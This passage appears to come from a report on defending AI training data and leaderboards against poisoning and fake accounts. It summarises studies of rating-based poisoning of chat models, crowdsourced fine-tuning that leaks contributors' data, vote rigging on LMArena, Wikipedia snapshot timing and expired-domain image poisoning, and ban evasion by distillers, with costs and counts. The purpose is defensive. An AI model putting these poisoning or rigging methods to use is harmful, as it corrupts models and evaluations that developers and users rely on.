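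Developers have little information here with which to blacklist attackers. In a separate count, 23 per cent of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) let people post without creating an account. Developers see only the web domain, which belongs to the site's owner, not the attacker. They would do better to strip out comments when they extract the text, or to filter them separately, as Graf and colleagues suggest, since neither requires knowing who wrote the comments.

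### Ratings and submitted conversations

Chatbot users have a more direct route into training, because developers deliberately collect their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates a single user who can type prompts and vote answers up or down but can't write the answers. The user asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one when it appears. This gets around the apparent safeguard that users can only rate what the model has written.

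The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker. Some of the false statements described an invented animal called a wag. The attack raised the rate at which the model picked the false description in multiple-choice tests from 5 to 51 per cent, or to 65 per cent if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?" With false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 80.7 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

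As in Souly's experiments, the number of poisoned items mattered more than their share. The effect became measurable at about 100 items, and with 10,000 ordinary ratings mixed in, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. One person could submit 100 ratings in an afternoon. If a developer used no more than ten ratings from any account, the attacker would need only ten accounts.

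The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 poisoned items, it wrote insecure code in 60 per cent of programming tasks but went back to its old answers about wags and the stock market. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 items were poisoned, it gave false answers only 16 per cent of the time. The team described the effects of a second common training method as comparable, but the figures they report are considerably lower, at 11 per cent in multiple choice and 5 per cent in open answers. A few hundred votes can evidently change which of two options a model picks, particularly if it already has partial knowledge of both. Getting it to state an invented fact in an open answer seems to take thousands, if it works at all. Commercial developers may also filter their feedback in ways that the experiment didn't reproduce.

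Some projects accept whole conversations, which lets an attacker write both sides. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who uses this to steal other people's contributions. The poisoned examples teach the model that, when asked for a question on a topic, it should reproduce one from its training data. Once the model is public, the attacker asks it for questions on several hundred topics and collects the outputs.

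The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,040 honest examples of mathematics or programming problems, with 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples added. Without poisoned examples, Qwen2.5-14B revealed 2.38 per cent of the honest contributors' questions almost word for word. With 50 it revealed 8.84 per cent, and with 100 the rate was no higher. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 1.90 to 5.85 per cent on the other dataset. The increase varied a lot between models, and in one case 100 poisoned examples raised the rate only from 1.19 to 1.28 per cent. A larger fine-tuning set gave no clear protection.

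The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker could only chat with a model that the developer hosted and so couldn't write the answers. In that setting, 100 poisoned examples raised the rate for Qwen2.5-14B to 3.49 per cent, compared with 8.44 per cent for direct submissions.

A reputation system would probably miss this attacker, because each poisoned example looks like a sensible exchange about mathematics. Furukawa and Oprea tried three programs that look for unusual text, and a language model that judged each example's quality and safety. The best program caught 39 per cent of the poisoned examples, but nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. The language model caught 4 per cent. A contributor who submits 50 such examples could finish with an excellent record without needing a second account.

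### Attacks that need a share of the data

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has a harder job than one who wants a backdoor, because the damage has to show on ordinary text, where each clean document counteracts it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments in which either gibberish or French translations of English text made up a set share of the training tokens, and the models were then tested on how well they predicted clean text. The harm from a given share depended on the size of the model and how far training had progressed, so there is no single percentage at which a model breaks.

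An attacker who must supply a fixed percentage of the training data needs more documents as the training set grows. The Covenant-72B run trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and 0.1 per cent of that is 1.1 billion, or around 5.5 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used. A single account that posted so much would be conspicuous, so the attacker has to spread the documents over many identities, and needs more of them as honest people contribute more. Fake participants also help an attacker in shared training, where the server often averages updates and each participant therefore has only a small effect on the result.

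### Votes, majorities and rankings

The outcome of a vote on a single item depends on who can vote on it. Common Voice sets a recording aside after two rejections, so an operator with two accounts can reject any clip that both accounts get to hear, however large the project is. But if the software assigns clips at random, two accounts will seldom receive the same clip, and the operator needs a substantial share of all the voters to decide many votes.

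Rankings combine votes on many items, and researchers have studied one of them closely. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes rank the models instead of training them, but reward models learn from the same kind of choice and often use the same formula. It gives each model a score ξ and sets the chance that model A beats model B at

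*P*(A beats B) = e^ξ_A / (e^ξ_A + e^ξ_B)

The site picks the scores that best fit all the votes.

An attacker needs only a very small share of the votes, because models next to each other in the ranking are often nearly tied. Suppose a model has won 52 per cent of 10,000 contests and the one above it has won 53 per cent. Ignoring the strength of their opponents, about 213 extra wins would close the gap. If both had taken part in 100,000 contests, it would take about 2,130, which is the same proportion.

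Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated such an attack on a copy of 1.7 million real votes. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but simple programs could recognise a chosen model from its answers with about 95 per cent accuracy. The simulated attacker kept sending prompts and voted only when the chosen model seemed to be one of the two. The site had well over a hundred models, so most prompts led to no vote. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, a limit of 100 prompts per account.

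| Move in the ranking | Votes cast | Prompts sent | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 180 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 2,060 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 240 |

Without a limit per account, one account could carry out the whole attack, and the main expense would be about $440 to build the recognition program. With a limit, the attacker must also pay for accounts, whose price depends on the log-in check. The number of prompts matters more here than the number of votes, since the site can count both. *InterPol* (2026) repeats the simulation on about 140,000 newer votes and finds that the number of votes needed stays roughly the same however the attacker recognises models, so better recognition presumably only reduces the number of wasted prompts.

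*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an attacker to waste almost no votes. All the scores depend on each other, so a vote between two other models can also help the attacker's model, for instance by lowering a close rival's score. In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, adding 20,000 votes to about 1.7 million raised a model by around ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in contests that included the model. In favourable cases, a few hundred votes were enough to gain a place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that some models are ranked so closely that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes, carefully chosen, can change the order at the top.

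In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 votes from LMArena and found that many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes. With up to 10,000, some rose by up to 20 places. The number of dishonest votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total. If that continues to hold, the same gain of two or three places on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, would take up to 100,000 dishonest votes. By contrast, a backdoor attacker would still need about 250 documents with a larger training set.

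All of these rankings were simulated. In early 2025 the site's managers told Huang's team that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate it and were adding a log-in to the existing bot checks and rate limits. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and got past its bot detection. In a separate simulation, they found that an attacker who supplied 10 per cent of the votes could change the rankings substantially.

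Judging voters by their record helps only against careless attackers. Min and colleagues tested a detector that flags users whose votes differ from other users' votes. When the attacker cast about a fifth of their votes normally, the detector's accuracy fell to 20 per cent, and the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its effect. An attacker can also spread votes across several accounts so that each has too few to judge. Min and colleagues also tried discarding improbable votes regardless of who cast them, but even under the strictest setting, the model the attacker was promoting rose six or seven places in the ranking.

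Fleisig and colleagues describe an attack that leaves even less evidence. The attacker picks a subject or language in which the favoured model is good, sends prompts only in that area, and votes honestly for the better answer. This method raised one model from 33rd to 18th place using prompts in Hungarian, and as few as 500 added contests could shift some rankings. Because every vote is honest, checking an account's votes one by one would reveal no reason to ban it.

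## When blacklisting deters an attacker

Most attackers eventually do something a project can recognise as bad, and the project blocks the identity responsible. Whether this stops the attack depends on how much of that identity's work the project can remove before a model trains on it, and on how much a new identity costs. If identities cost ten cents each, catching 99 of every 100 in time still adds only a few hundred dollars to the cost of a small backdoor.

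### From a bad item to a clean model

A complete ban takes five steps. The project detects a bad item, attributes it to an identity, blocks that identity, removes its earlier contributions, and retrains any model already trained on them. Each step can fail differently.

Detection is slow when staff check only a sample. If the road sign project rechecks one label in a hundred, an average of 99 false labels get through before staff check one. Some poisoned data also passes inspection, as most of Furukawa and Oprea's poisoned conversations did.

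Attribution requires a record of who sent what. Google's early system for training on phones kept no such record, and a web crawler rarely has one. Even a correct attribution identifies only an account, so the attacker can open another after that one is blocked.

Removal works only on copies that the project controls. If Mozilla leaves a speaker's clips out of the next Common Voice release, everybody who downloaded the last one still has them. In shared training there may be nothing to delete, because the server has averaged the bad update into the model and every later update builds on the result. The project would have to go back to a copy of the model saved before the first bad update and repeat all the training since.

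Retraining is the most expensive step, because starting again without a few hundred documents would cost nearly as much as the original training. A developer might instead continue training on clean text. This slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but few developers would want to rely on it. In most cases, a ban can therefore undo harm only if it comes before training.

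### Bans that come too late

Wikipedia shows how much depends on timing. Its volunteers revert vandalism unusually quickly, within a few minutes on average, but developers usually train on snapshots instead of the live site. Snapshots are complete copies that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, and each one keeps whatever was on a page when the copying program reached it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how often an attacker could place an edit just before that moment. If the attacker succeeded, the poison would stay in the training data even if editors reverted the edit and banned the account an hour later.

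At the time, the English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each took nearly a day. The programs copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. They also found that about 32 per cent of reversions between January 2021 and June 2022 came more than an hour after the edit.

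Combining the two, they estimated that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits would get into the snapshot. To keep the estimate cautious, they counted an edit as too late for the snapshot whenever it might have been, and as reverted whenever an editor might have reached it in time. Across the other languages they studied, the rates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, and 22 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. The estimate leaves out Wikipedia's limits on how fast one account can edit and its bans on internet addresses, both of which would lower it. It also assumes one attempt per article, and an attacker who kept trying would do better. The team made no edits of their own, so nobody knows how a real attempt would have gone.

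One of the two remedies Carlini and colleagues suggested was to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so a random malicious edit would be gone before the copying program arrived in about 89.5 per cent of cases. But this holds only if the attacker can't use fresh accounts to restore the text after each reversion, so it depends on how hard it is to get new accounts.

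The other remedy was to delay the release of each snapshot and apply any corrections that editors made in the meantime. Editors had reverted half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90 per cent after a day, so a one-day delay would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth of what remained after five minutes. The delay doesn't require knowing who the attacker is, and it works equally well against new and old accounts. The corrections would have to come from trusted moderators, or an attacker could use the waiting period to delete other people's honest text.

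A holding period suits any project that can accept the delay. Common Voice already waits up to three months between releases, which gives listeners time to report bad clips. The web as a whole has no equivalent of Wikipedia's editors, so holding back a crawl for a day would achieve little.

### The break-even point

The cost of getting past a blacklist can be put in a formula. Suppose an attack needs *n* items in the training set, and the project accepts *k* items from each identity. Let *r* be the chance that the project catches an identity and removes its items before training, and *c* the replacement cost. An identity leaves behind *k* items if it escapes and none if it doesn't, so on average it leaves *k*(1 − *r*). The attacker therefore needs *n* / (*k*(1 − *r*)) identities, and the expected cost is

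*C* = *cn* / (*k*(1 − *r*))

The table illustrates this with a calculation for a backdoor that needs 250 items, at ten items per identity. The numbers don't describe any real project.

| Chance of being caught in time (*r*) | Identities needed | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | $2.50 | $125 |
| 0.9 | 250 | $25 | $1,250 |
| 0.99 | 2,500 | $250 | $12,500 |

Catching half of an attacker's identities only doubles the attacker's costs, while catching 90 per cent multiplies them by ten and catching 99 per cent by a hundred. The price of an identity matters just as much. A project that catches nobody but makes each identity cost $5 imposes a higher cost than one that catches 90 per cent of identities that cost ten cents each.

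The same formula applies to Wikipedia. If 6.5 per cent of malicious edits survive, *r* is 0.935, and poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,850 edits. At ten edits per account, an attacker would need 385 accounts, which would cost less than $40 at ten cents each.

An attacker breaks even when *C* equals the value of the goal. For a goal worth $10,000, a project whose identities cost $5 each has to catch 98.75 per cent of them, missing no more than one in 80. If a replacement costs $60, as heron7's did once her six hours of labelling were counted, the project needs to catch only 85 per cent. If identities cost ten cents, it can miss no more than one in 4,000. No real detector is likely to be that accurate, so a blacklist on ten-cent identities is close to useless as a deterrent for goals of that value.

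The calculation rests on three assumptions. The first is that the project catches each identity independently of the others. This may make a backdoor attack look easier than it is, because every poisoned item contains the same trigger. A project that finds one such item can search for the trigger and delete every item that contains it, whichever account sent it. The second assumption is that the price per account is constant, although somebody who wants 2,500 accounts might get a discount or exhaust the cheap supply. The third is that the project can't link accounts to each other. If it can, catching one may expose the rest.

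The formula also gives an average, which is exact for an attacker who can see each ban and keeps adding identities until enough have survived. An attacker who has to commit everything before seeing any bans needs about a third more than that average to be 95 per cent sure of reaching 250 items.

Attackers also have some control over *r*, because an identity that submits fewer bad items gives the project fewer chances to catch it. Suppose the project catches each bad item with probability *d*, and deletes everything from an identity after one catch. An identity with *k* bad items then survives with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*, and the expected cost becomes

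*C* = *cn* / (*k*(1 − *d*)^*k*)

The attacker spends least by submitting about 1/*d* items per identity. If the project catches 1 per cent of bad items, that is about 100 items each, and seven identities are enough for the 250-item backdoor. If it catches 10 per cent, the attacker needs about 72 identities, which cost $7.20 at the lower price or $360 at the higher. Even if it catches half of all bad items, 500 identities are enough, at a cost of $50 or $2,500.

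An attacker who paces the work like this loses between half and three quarters of the identities. The values of 0.9 and 0.99 in the table therefore apply to a careless attacker, or to a project that spots nearly every bad item immediately. Raising *c* helps the project more against a patient attacker than adding another round of checks does, unless the checks are very good.

### When a ban works like a recurring fee

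Margolin and Levine (2008), in *Quantifying Resistance to the Sybil Attack*, approached the same problem from the attacker's budget. They defined a system's *Sybil valuation*, written γ, as the smallest ratio of the value of the attacker's goal to the cost of one identity at which an attack pays. If the goal is worth *v* and an identity costs *f*, the attack is worthwhile when

*v* ≥ γ*f*

When γ is high, an attacker needs many identities to succeed, so a modest price for each is enough to protect the system. For the 250-item backdoor, γ is the number of identities needed, and the table's 25, 250 and 2,500 are the backdoor's Sybil valuations at three levels of detection. A defender can raise γ by improving detection, or raise *f* by making sign-up more expensive.

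The main example was Tor, the anonymity network. Its 1,373 routers came to $54.92, or 4 cents each, so anybody who valued the goal at more than $54.92 would gain by attacking. The protection depends on how often the fee is charged. A one-time fee would give an attacker a lasting presence in the network for $54.92, while a daily fee would raise the cost to about $20,000 a year.

Margolin and Levine preferred recurring fees because a one-time fee matters less each time an attacker reuses the identity. A one-time fee large enough to deter attackers despite this would also turn away honest newcomers, who must pay it before they know whether they want to stay. A recurring fee can be small because an attacker pays it for every identity in every period, while an honest participant pays it for only one identity.

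A ban can have the same effect, since the operator pays *c* for another identity each time the project blocks one. A ban is fairer than a fee in that honest contributors pay nothing unless the project bans them. But each ban costs the attacker only as much as a replacement identity. If a project bans an attacker's account every week and a new one costs ten cents, the attacker can keep poisoning the data for ten cents a week.

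The comparison with Tor is limited because an attacker who wants to watch Tor traffic must stay in the network, whereas poisoned data stays in a training set after its contributor leaves. Somebody who adds 250 poisoned items in a week pays a weekly fee only once, and the items go into every later version of the dataset at no further charge. Against such an attack, a recurring fee is no better than a one-time fee of the same size, and a ban after the last item is in does the attacker no harm unless the items are also removed. Bans and recurring fees work better against attackers who must keep contributing, such as people trying to keep a chatbot at the top of a ranking as new votes come in.

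### How operators replace banned accounts

The best public evidence on large-scale replacement of banned accounts comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Some companies do this to rivals' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The account operators were customers breaking the terms of service, and they contributed nothing to Claude's training. But Anthropic, like a data project, had to keep out operators who could open new accounts.

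Bans did not keep the laboratories out. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so they went through resellers with large pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, so replacements were ready before the bans came. It also mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to see.

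The number of accounts is also a poor measure of an attack's size. In February's campaigns, each account carried about 670 exchanges on average. Mediafax's *Hackerii lasă AI-ul să lucreze în locul lor. Avertismentul Anthropic* reports that Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges made between May and July 2026 through just over 3,500 accounts. That is around 43,000 exchanges per account, about 65 times as many as in February's campaigns. In the break-even formula, *k* grew by the same factor, so the operators needed to spend far less on accounts for each exchange.

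Getting past stricter sign-up checks was also cheap. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an open market in resold access, with prices as low as a tenth of the official price. Its customers include students, professors and hobbyists as well as laboratories. American AI companies added location blocks, phone checks, card requirements and live face checks, and sellers found a way around each.

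One of those ways is to pay real people. Cheng interviewed some of these workers in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*. One woman earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, for opening an account and buying a subscription with a payment card the brokers supplied. A student who recruited others said each completed job paid 50,000 rupiah, about $3, of which the recruit got 30,000 and she kept the rest. Some devices required a face check, and the job ended if the check failed.

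The broker also pays for the subscription and for failed attempts, so $3 is only part of the replacement cost. That is still a small fraction of the $200 starting price that Fadilpašić reported for an invented identity with documents. A check that requires a real face and a real identity card may add only a few dollars to *c* where people will sell theirs for so little. The check does slow bulk buying, because someone has to find these people. One group of sellers was travelling around Indonesia by motorcycle to do so.

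In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Bans were part of the effort, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* puts the number of banned accounts in the tens of thousands. But Anthropic had been banning accounts in February too, so bans alone are unlikely to explain the drop.

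The new measures mostly made each account less useful to a distiller. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving Claude's reasoning transcripts, the data distillers want most, between accounts. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract them. Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent abusers and bills them for the queries it blocks. If an account yields a tenth as much data, the operator needs ten times as many accounts to collect the same amount, whatever the price of each account. The charge for blocked queries recurs and falls mainly on people who trigger the classifier, and opening a new account does not avoid it.

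Most of this would carry over to data contribution. A project can cap how many items it takes from an identity, or give each item less weight. Bans would work better there, because a project that catches an account before training can delete everything it sent. Anthropic can't take back an answer once a distiller has saved it, so its bans protect only future answers. The charge for blocked queries is harder to copy, since volunteers pay nothing now and would probably leave if a project billed them for rejected clips.

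The measures were expensive for Anthropic, which said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A volunteer project that bans an account by mistake loses data rather than revenue.

### Blocking whole domains

A blacklist for web text is a list of domains, and blocking a domain works best when one operator wrote everything on the site. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as the site of an American think tank and was meant to make chatbots argue for Israel. An advertising firm built it with nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government, received through subcontracts. The site published more than half a million words in nine days, including about a hundred reports with no named authors, 73 of them within two days.

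A developer could block that domain without losing any honest text, and the speed of publication would have been a good reason to look at it. But the operator could publish the same hundred reports under another domain the next day. If a new domain with hosting cost $100, a million dollars would buy 10,000 of them. Most of the expense is in writing the reports, which the operator keeps after a ban. A developer can detect reused reports by comparing new pages with those it has already rejected, although the operator can use a language model to reword a hundred reports quickly.

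The effect on a finished chatbot is probably much smaller than the effort suggests. Graf and colleagues put a comparable amount of text favouring particular companies into their largest model's training data, and most of its effect disappeared after the model was trained to act as an assistant. That model was also far smaller than a commercial chatbot and was trained on far less other text. A site like this may have more influence through web search, when a chatbot looks up pages while answering a question. Blocking the domain would work better there, because the block takes effect immediately, without retraining.

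An attacker can also take over a domain with a good record instead of registering a new one. Domain registrations expire if the owner stops paying, and anybody can then buy the name. Carlini and colleagues studied image collections that are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, so that each user has to download the pictures. Whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.01 per cent. In the researchers' test on a private copy, altering 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

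A blacklist gives no protection here, because the domains were added to the dataset under honest owners. An attacker can replace a blocked domain for the price of another, and gets the previous owner's standing with it. The researchers bought some of these domains to see who was still downloading from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that somebody had already tried this attack and found none. One repurchased domain was returning different images, but its owner was only showing advertisements.

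They proposed publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, so that a download program could reject any file that had changed since the project first recorded it. Six of the collections have since done so. The check is very effective because it doesn't depend on who owns the domain, but it also rejects many legitimate images. Of 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the original file exactly. Site owners had resized or re-encoded most of the others. Enforcing the check would discard 1.8 million images that were still online, although nobody had yet seen an attacker of the kind it guards against.

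A developer could instead accept a claim only if it appears on several domains. An attacker would then need several domains, and the developer would again have to tell independent sources from one operator using many names. Carlini's team concluded that, for the web at large, any choice of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best".

### Honest contributors who get banned

Stricter rules catch more attackers but also ban more innocent people. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and overturned 1,700 of the bans, or roughly 3 per cent of those appealed. The true rate of wrongful bans could be higher or lower, because some honest users never appeal and some users who do appeal deserved the ban. Appeals probably come disproportionately from honest people, since somebody who has lost years of saved work has far more reason to appeal than an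 operator with a stock of ten-cent accounts.

A low error rate per item can produce a high error rate per person. Anthropic's classifier for distillation wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand requests, according to The Straits Times. Suppose Common Voice had a synthetic-speech detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand genuine clips, and banned any speaker after a single flag. The average English speaker, with 26 clips, would have a 2.6 per cent chance of being wrongly banned, while the average Kabardian speaker, with 486, would have a 38 per cent chance. The rule would tend to remove the most productive volunteers first, and with retroactive removal it would also delete their recordings.

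Waiting for a second flag would reduce the Kabardian speaker's risk to about 9 per cent, but it would also help attackers. If the detector caught 10 per cent of bad items, the 250-item attack would take about 32 identities instead of 72, even if the project deleted the item behind each first flag. It would be better to judge contributors by the share of their items that the detector flags, since an honest speaker could get one flag in 486 clips by chance. But an attacker can lower that share by submitting a lot of good work along with the bad.

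Attackers could also try to cause wrongful bans. If other users' reports were enough to get a speaker banned and their clips deleted, a few fake accounts could do more damage to a small collection like the Kabardian one by reporting its most productive speakers than by submitting bad recordings. Human review before any removal would prevent most of this, but it would slow the response to real attacks.

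An innocent volunteer usually loses more from a ban than an attacker does. The volunteer may not know what the project objected to, and may not think of opening a second account or may consider it dishonest. If a ban costs an attacker ten cents but drives an honest volunteer away for good, the harm from even a small share of wrongful bans can outweigh the benefit of the rightful ones.

Banning an internet address can block people who have never used the project. A household, school or office often has one public address, and some mobile networks put many customers behind the same one. If 500 students share an address and one of them submits poisoned labels, banning the address shuts out the other 499, while the attacker can switch to a phone connection within a minute. Addresses also change when nobody is trying to hide. Carlini and colleagues saw some people pause while downloading image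 collections and return a few hours later from a different address. Whoever gets the old address next inherits any ban on it, so address bans should expire within hours or days, even when the account ban is permanent.

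## Making new contributors earn influence

A project can't effectively punish a blocked operator beyond making them a newcomer again, because the operator can abandon the old name and sign up under another. A ban is therefore only as severe as the disadvantages of being new, and it is no penalty at all where new accounts are free and get full trust immediately. Such a project has to reward good records instead of punishing bad ones, because an operator who changes names escapes any punishment but loses the rewards earned under the old name.

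A project that rewards contributors for good records treats everyone else worse. *Newcomer dues* are the worse treatment that every new identity must accept before the project trusts it. For example, the road sign project required heron7's operator to label 200 photographs before it stopped checking her work.

### The price of free names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculated how much a community loses by charging dues and asked whether it could do better. In their model, players from a large group meet in random pairs each period, and each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. If both defect, both get nothing. A player therefore always gets 1 more in that period by defecting than by cooperating, but each defection lowers the pair's total by 1.

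At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives. Everyone can look up the record of every name. But players can take a new name for free, and then nobody can tell them from real newcomers.

When players can't change names, a simple rule deters everyone from cheating: cooperate with everyone except a player who broke the rule last time. An offender gains 1 and then loses 2 when the next partner retaliates. If players can change names freely, the offender keeps the gain of 1, takes a new name and meets a partner who cooperates with newcomers. Punishing only past offenders then deters no one, because partners can't recognize them.

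The group could instead punish everybody, by agreeing that all players will defect forever after a single defection. This works in theory because nobody wants to defect first, but in practice one mistake, or one person who enjoys causing trouble, ends all cooperation. A milder version, in which the group resumes cooperating after a few periods, also fails in a large group because somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

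Friedman and Resnick describe a strategy they call "paying your dues". Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two established players in good standing. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player may defect, which transfers value from the newcomer to the established player. They found a real example in online trading of *Magic* cards, where the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

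The dues have to be just heavy enough to cancel the gain from cheating. A cheat gains 1 and, with probability 1 − α, is still around in the next period as a newcomer. There the cheat loses 2 if paired with an established player who demands dues, and loses 1 if paired with another newcomer, from whom they could otherwise have collected dues themselves. If established players demand dues with probability *q*, the expected loss is

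(1 − α) × *q* × [2(1 − α) + α] = *q*(1 − α)(2 − α)

Setting this equal to the gain of 1 gives *q* = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)). The chance that a given player is established and meets a newcomer is α(1 − α). Multiplying the two shows that players defect in a fraction α/(2 − α) of all their choices. Each defection costs 1, so the average payoff per player and period is

*V* = 1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players are replaced each period, *V* is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.947. If a fifth are replaced, it is 1 − 0.2/1.8, or about 0.889. The community loses 5 per cent of its value in the first case and 11 per cent in the second, so dues are a heavier burden where people come and go quickly.

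The main theorem is that no other stable arrangement does substantially better, provided the group is large enough that mistakes happen all the time. The proof first shows that established players must expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers on average, or somebody would gain by cheating and starting again. It then shows that letting established players take from newcomers creates this gap with the least waste, because it makes established players better off as well as newcomers worse off. Schemes that only hold newcomers back, for example by limiting them to small stakes, waste more. For a data project, this suggests that dues should be work the project can use. Requiring 200 correct labels is better than requiring a month's wait, and much better than requiring 200 labels that the project throws away.

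Some of the theorem's conditions fit data projects badly. It requires that mistakes are rare and that fewer than 30 per cent of players are replaced in each period. Above about 38 per cent, the formula for *q* exceeds 1, so a single period of dues can't deter cheating even if every established player demands them. The theorem also assumes that all players value the payoffs equally, that the record of past play is complete and public, and that nobody knows in advance when they will leave. Each player is assumed to use one name at a time, so the result covers whitewashing but not an operator who outvotes others with a hundred names at once. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees and identifiers limited to one per person, which avoid the need to mistreat newcomers but have their own problems.

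### Algorithms that limit a newcomer's influence

The dues in this model are the same for everyone. Designers of recommendation sites, where strangers' votes decide what a user sees, have tried to base each voter's influence on how much that voter has helped so far. Resnick and Sami proposed one such algorithm in *The influence limiter* (2007) and explained it more briefly in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

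The influence limiter serves one user at a time and handles the ratings of an item in the order they arrive. Suppose the site predicts that a reader has a 50 per cent chance of liking an article, and a new rating would raise this to 80 per cent. The rater earns credit if the reader later likes the article, because the rating improved the prediction, and loses credit if the reader dislikes it. The algorithm limits how far each rater can move the next prediction, so that the harm they could do never exceeds the credit they have earned plus a small starting allowance. If an attacker has *S* identities, the site can keep total damage below a limit *B* by setting the allowance at *B*/*S*.

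This handles an attacker who builds up credit and then uses it to do harm, because the harm can exceed the earlier help by at most the allowance. The guarantee holds for any share of honest raters, but only if the attacker has no more than *S* identities. If the site allows for 1,000 identities and a total damage of 10, each newcomer can do 0.01 of damage, so an attacker with 10,000 identities can do 100.

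The site could prepare for 10,000 identities from the start, but it would then ignore more of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of *S*/*B*. In this example, a tenfold increase in *S* raises the loss by only about half. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order, because a lucky guesser looks like a knowledgeable rater until both have rated many items. A site protected against an unlimited number of identities would therefore have to ignore everybody. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) limits the damage done by each malicious user in a different setting, where the total also depends on how many such users there are.

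*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) partly gets round this by assuming more about the honest voters. Its algorithm recommends items that are either good or bad, such as news stories, and counts only votes in favour. Every identity starts with no trust. If the combined trust of an item's voters reaches a threshold, the algorithm may recommend that item. If no item reaches the threshold, the algorithm picks one at random.

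If a random pick was good, the algorithm divides a fixed amount of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for the item. If a pick was bad, the algorithm halves its voters' trust. If a pick was good but had already reached the threshold, nobody gains trust, because the user would have received the item anyway. Without this last rule, many fake voters could earn trust by voting for obviously good items, and each could later use that trust to promote a bad one. However, the rule also lets attackers stop honest voters from earning trust by voting for a good item until it passes the threshold.

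The expected number of bad recommendations over a user's whole time on the site is at most

((1 + 2*g*) / (*gu*)) × *D* × log₂(4(*W* + *M*))

with the logarithm rounded up. Here *g* is the share of items that are good, *W* the largest number of honest votes on any item and *M* the largest number of fake ones. *D* is the smallest number of honest, like-minded voters who between them have voted for a share *u* of the good items. Suppose half the items are good, five voters cover 60 per cent of those, and no item gets more than 1,000 honest votes. With a million fake votes per item the limit is about 730 bad recommendations, and with a billion it is about 1,070. Somebody who reads 20 stories a day would see that many bad ones among 7,300 in a year. Yu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

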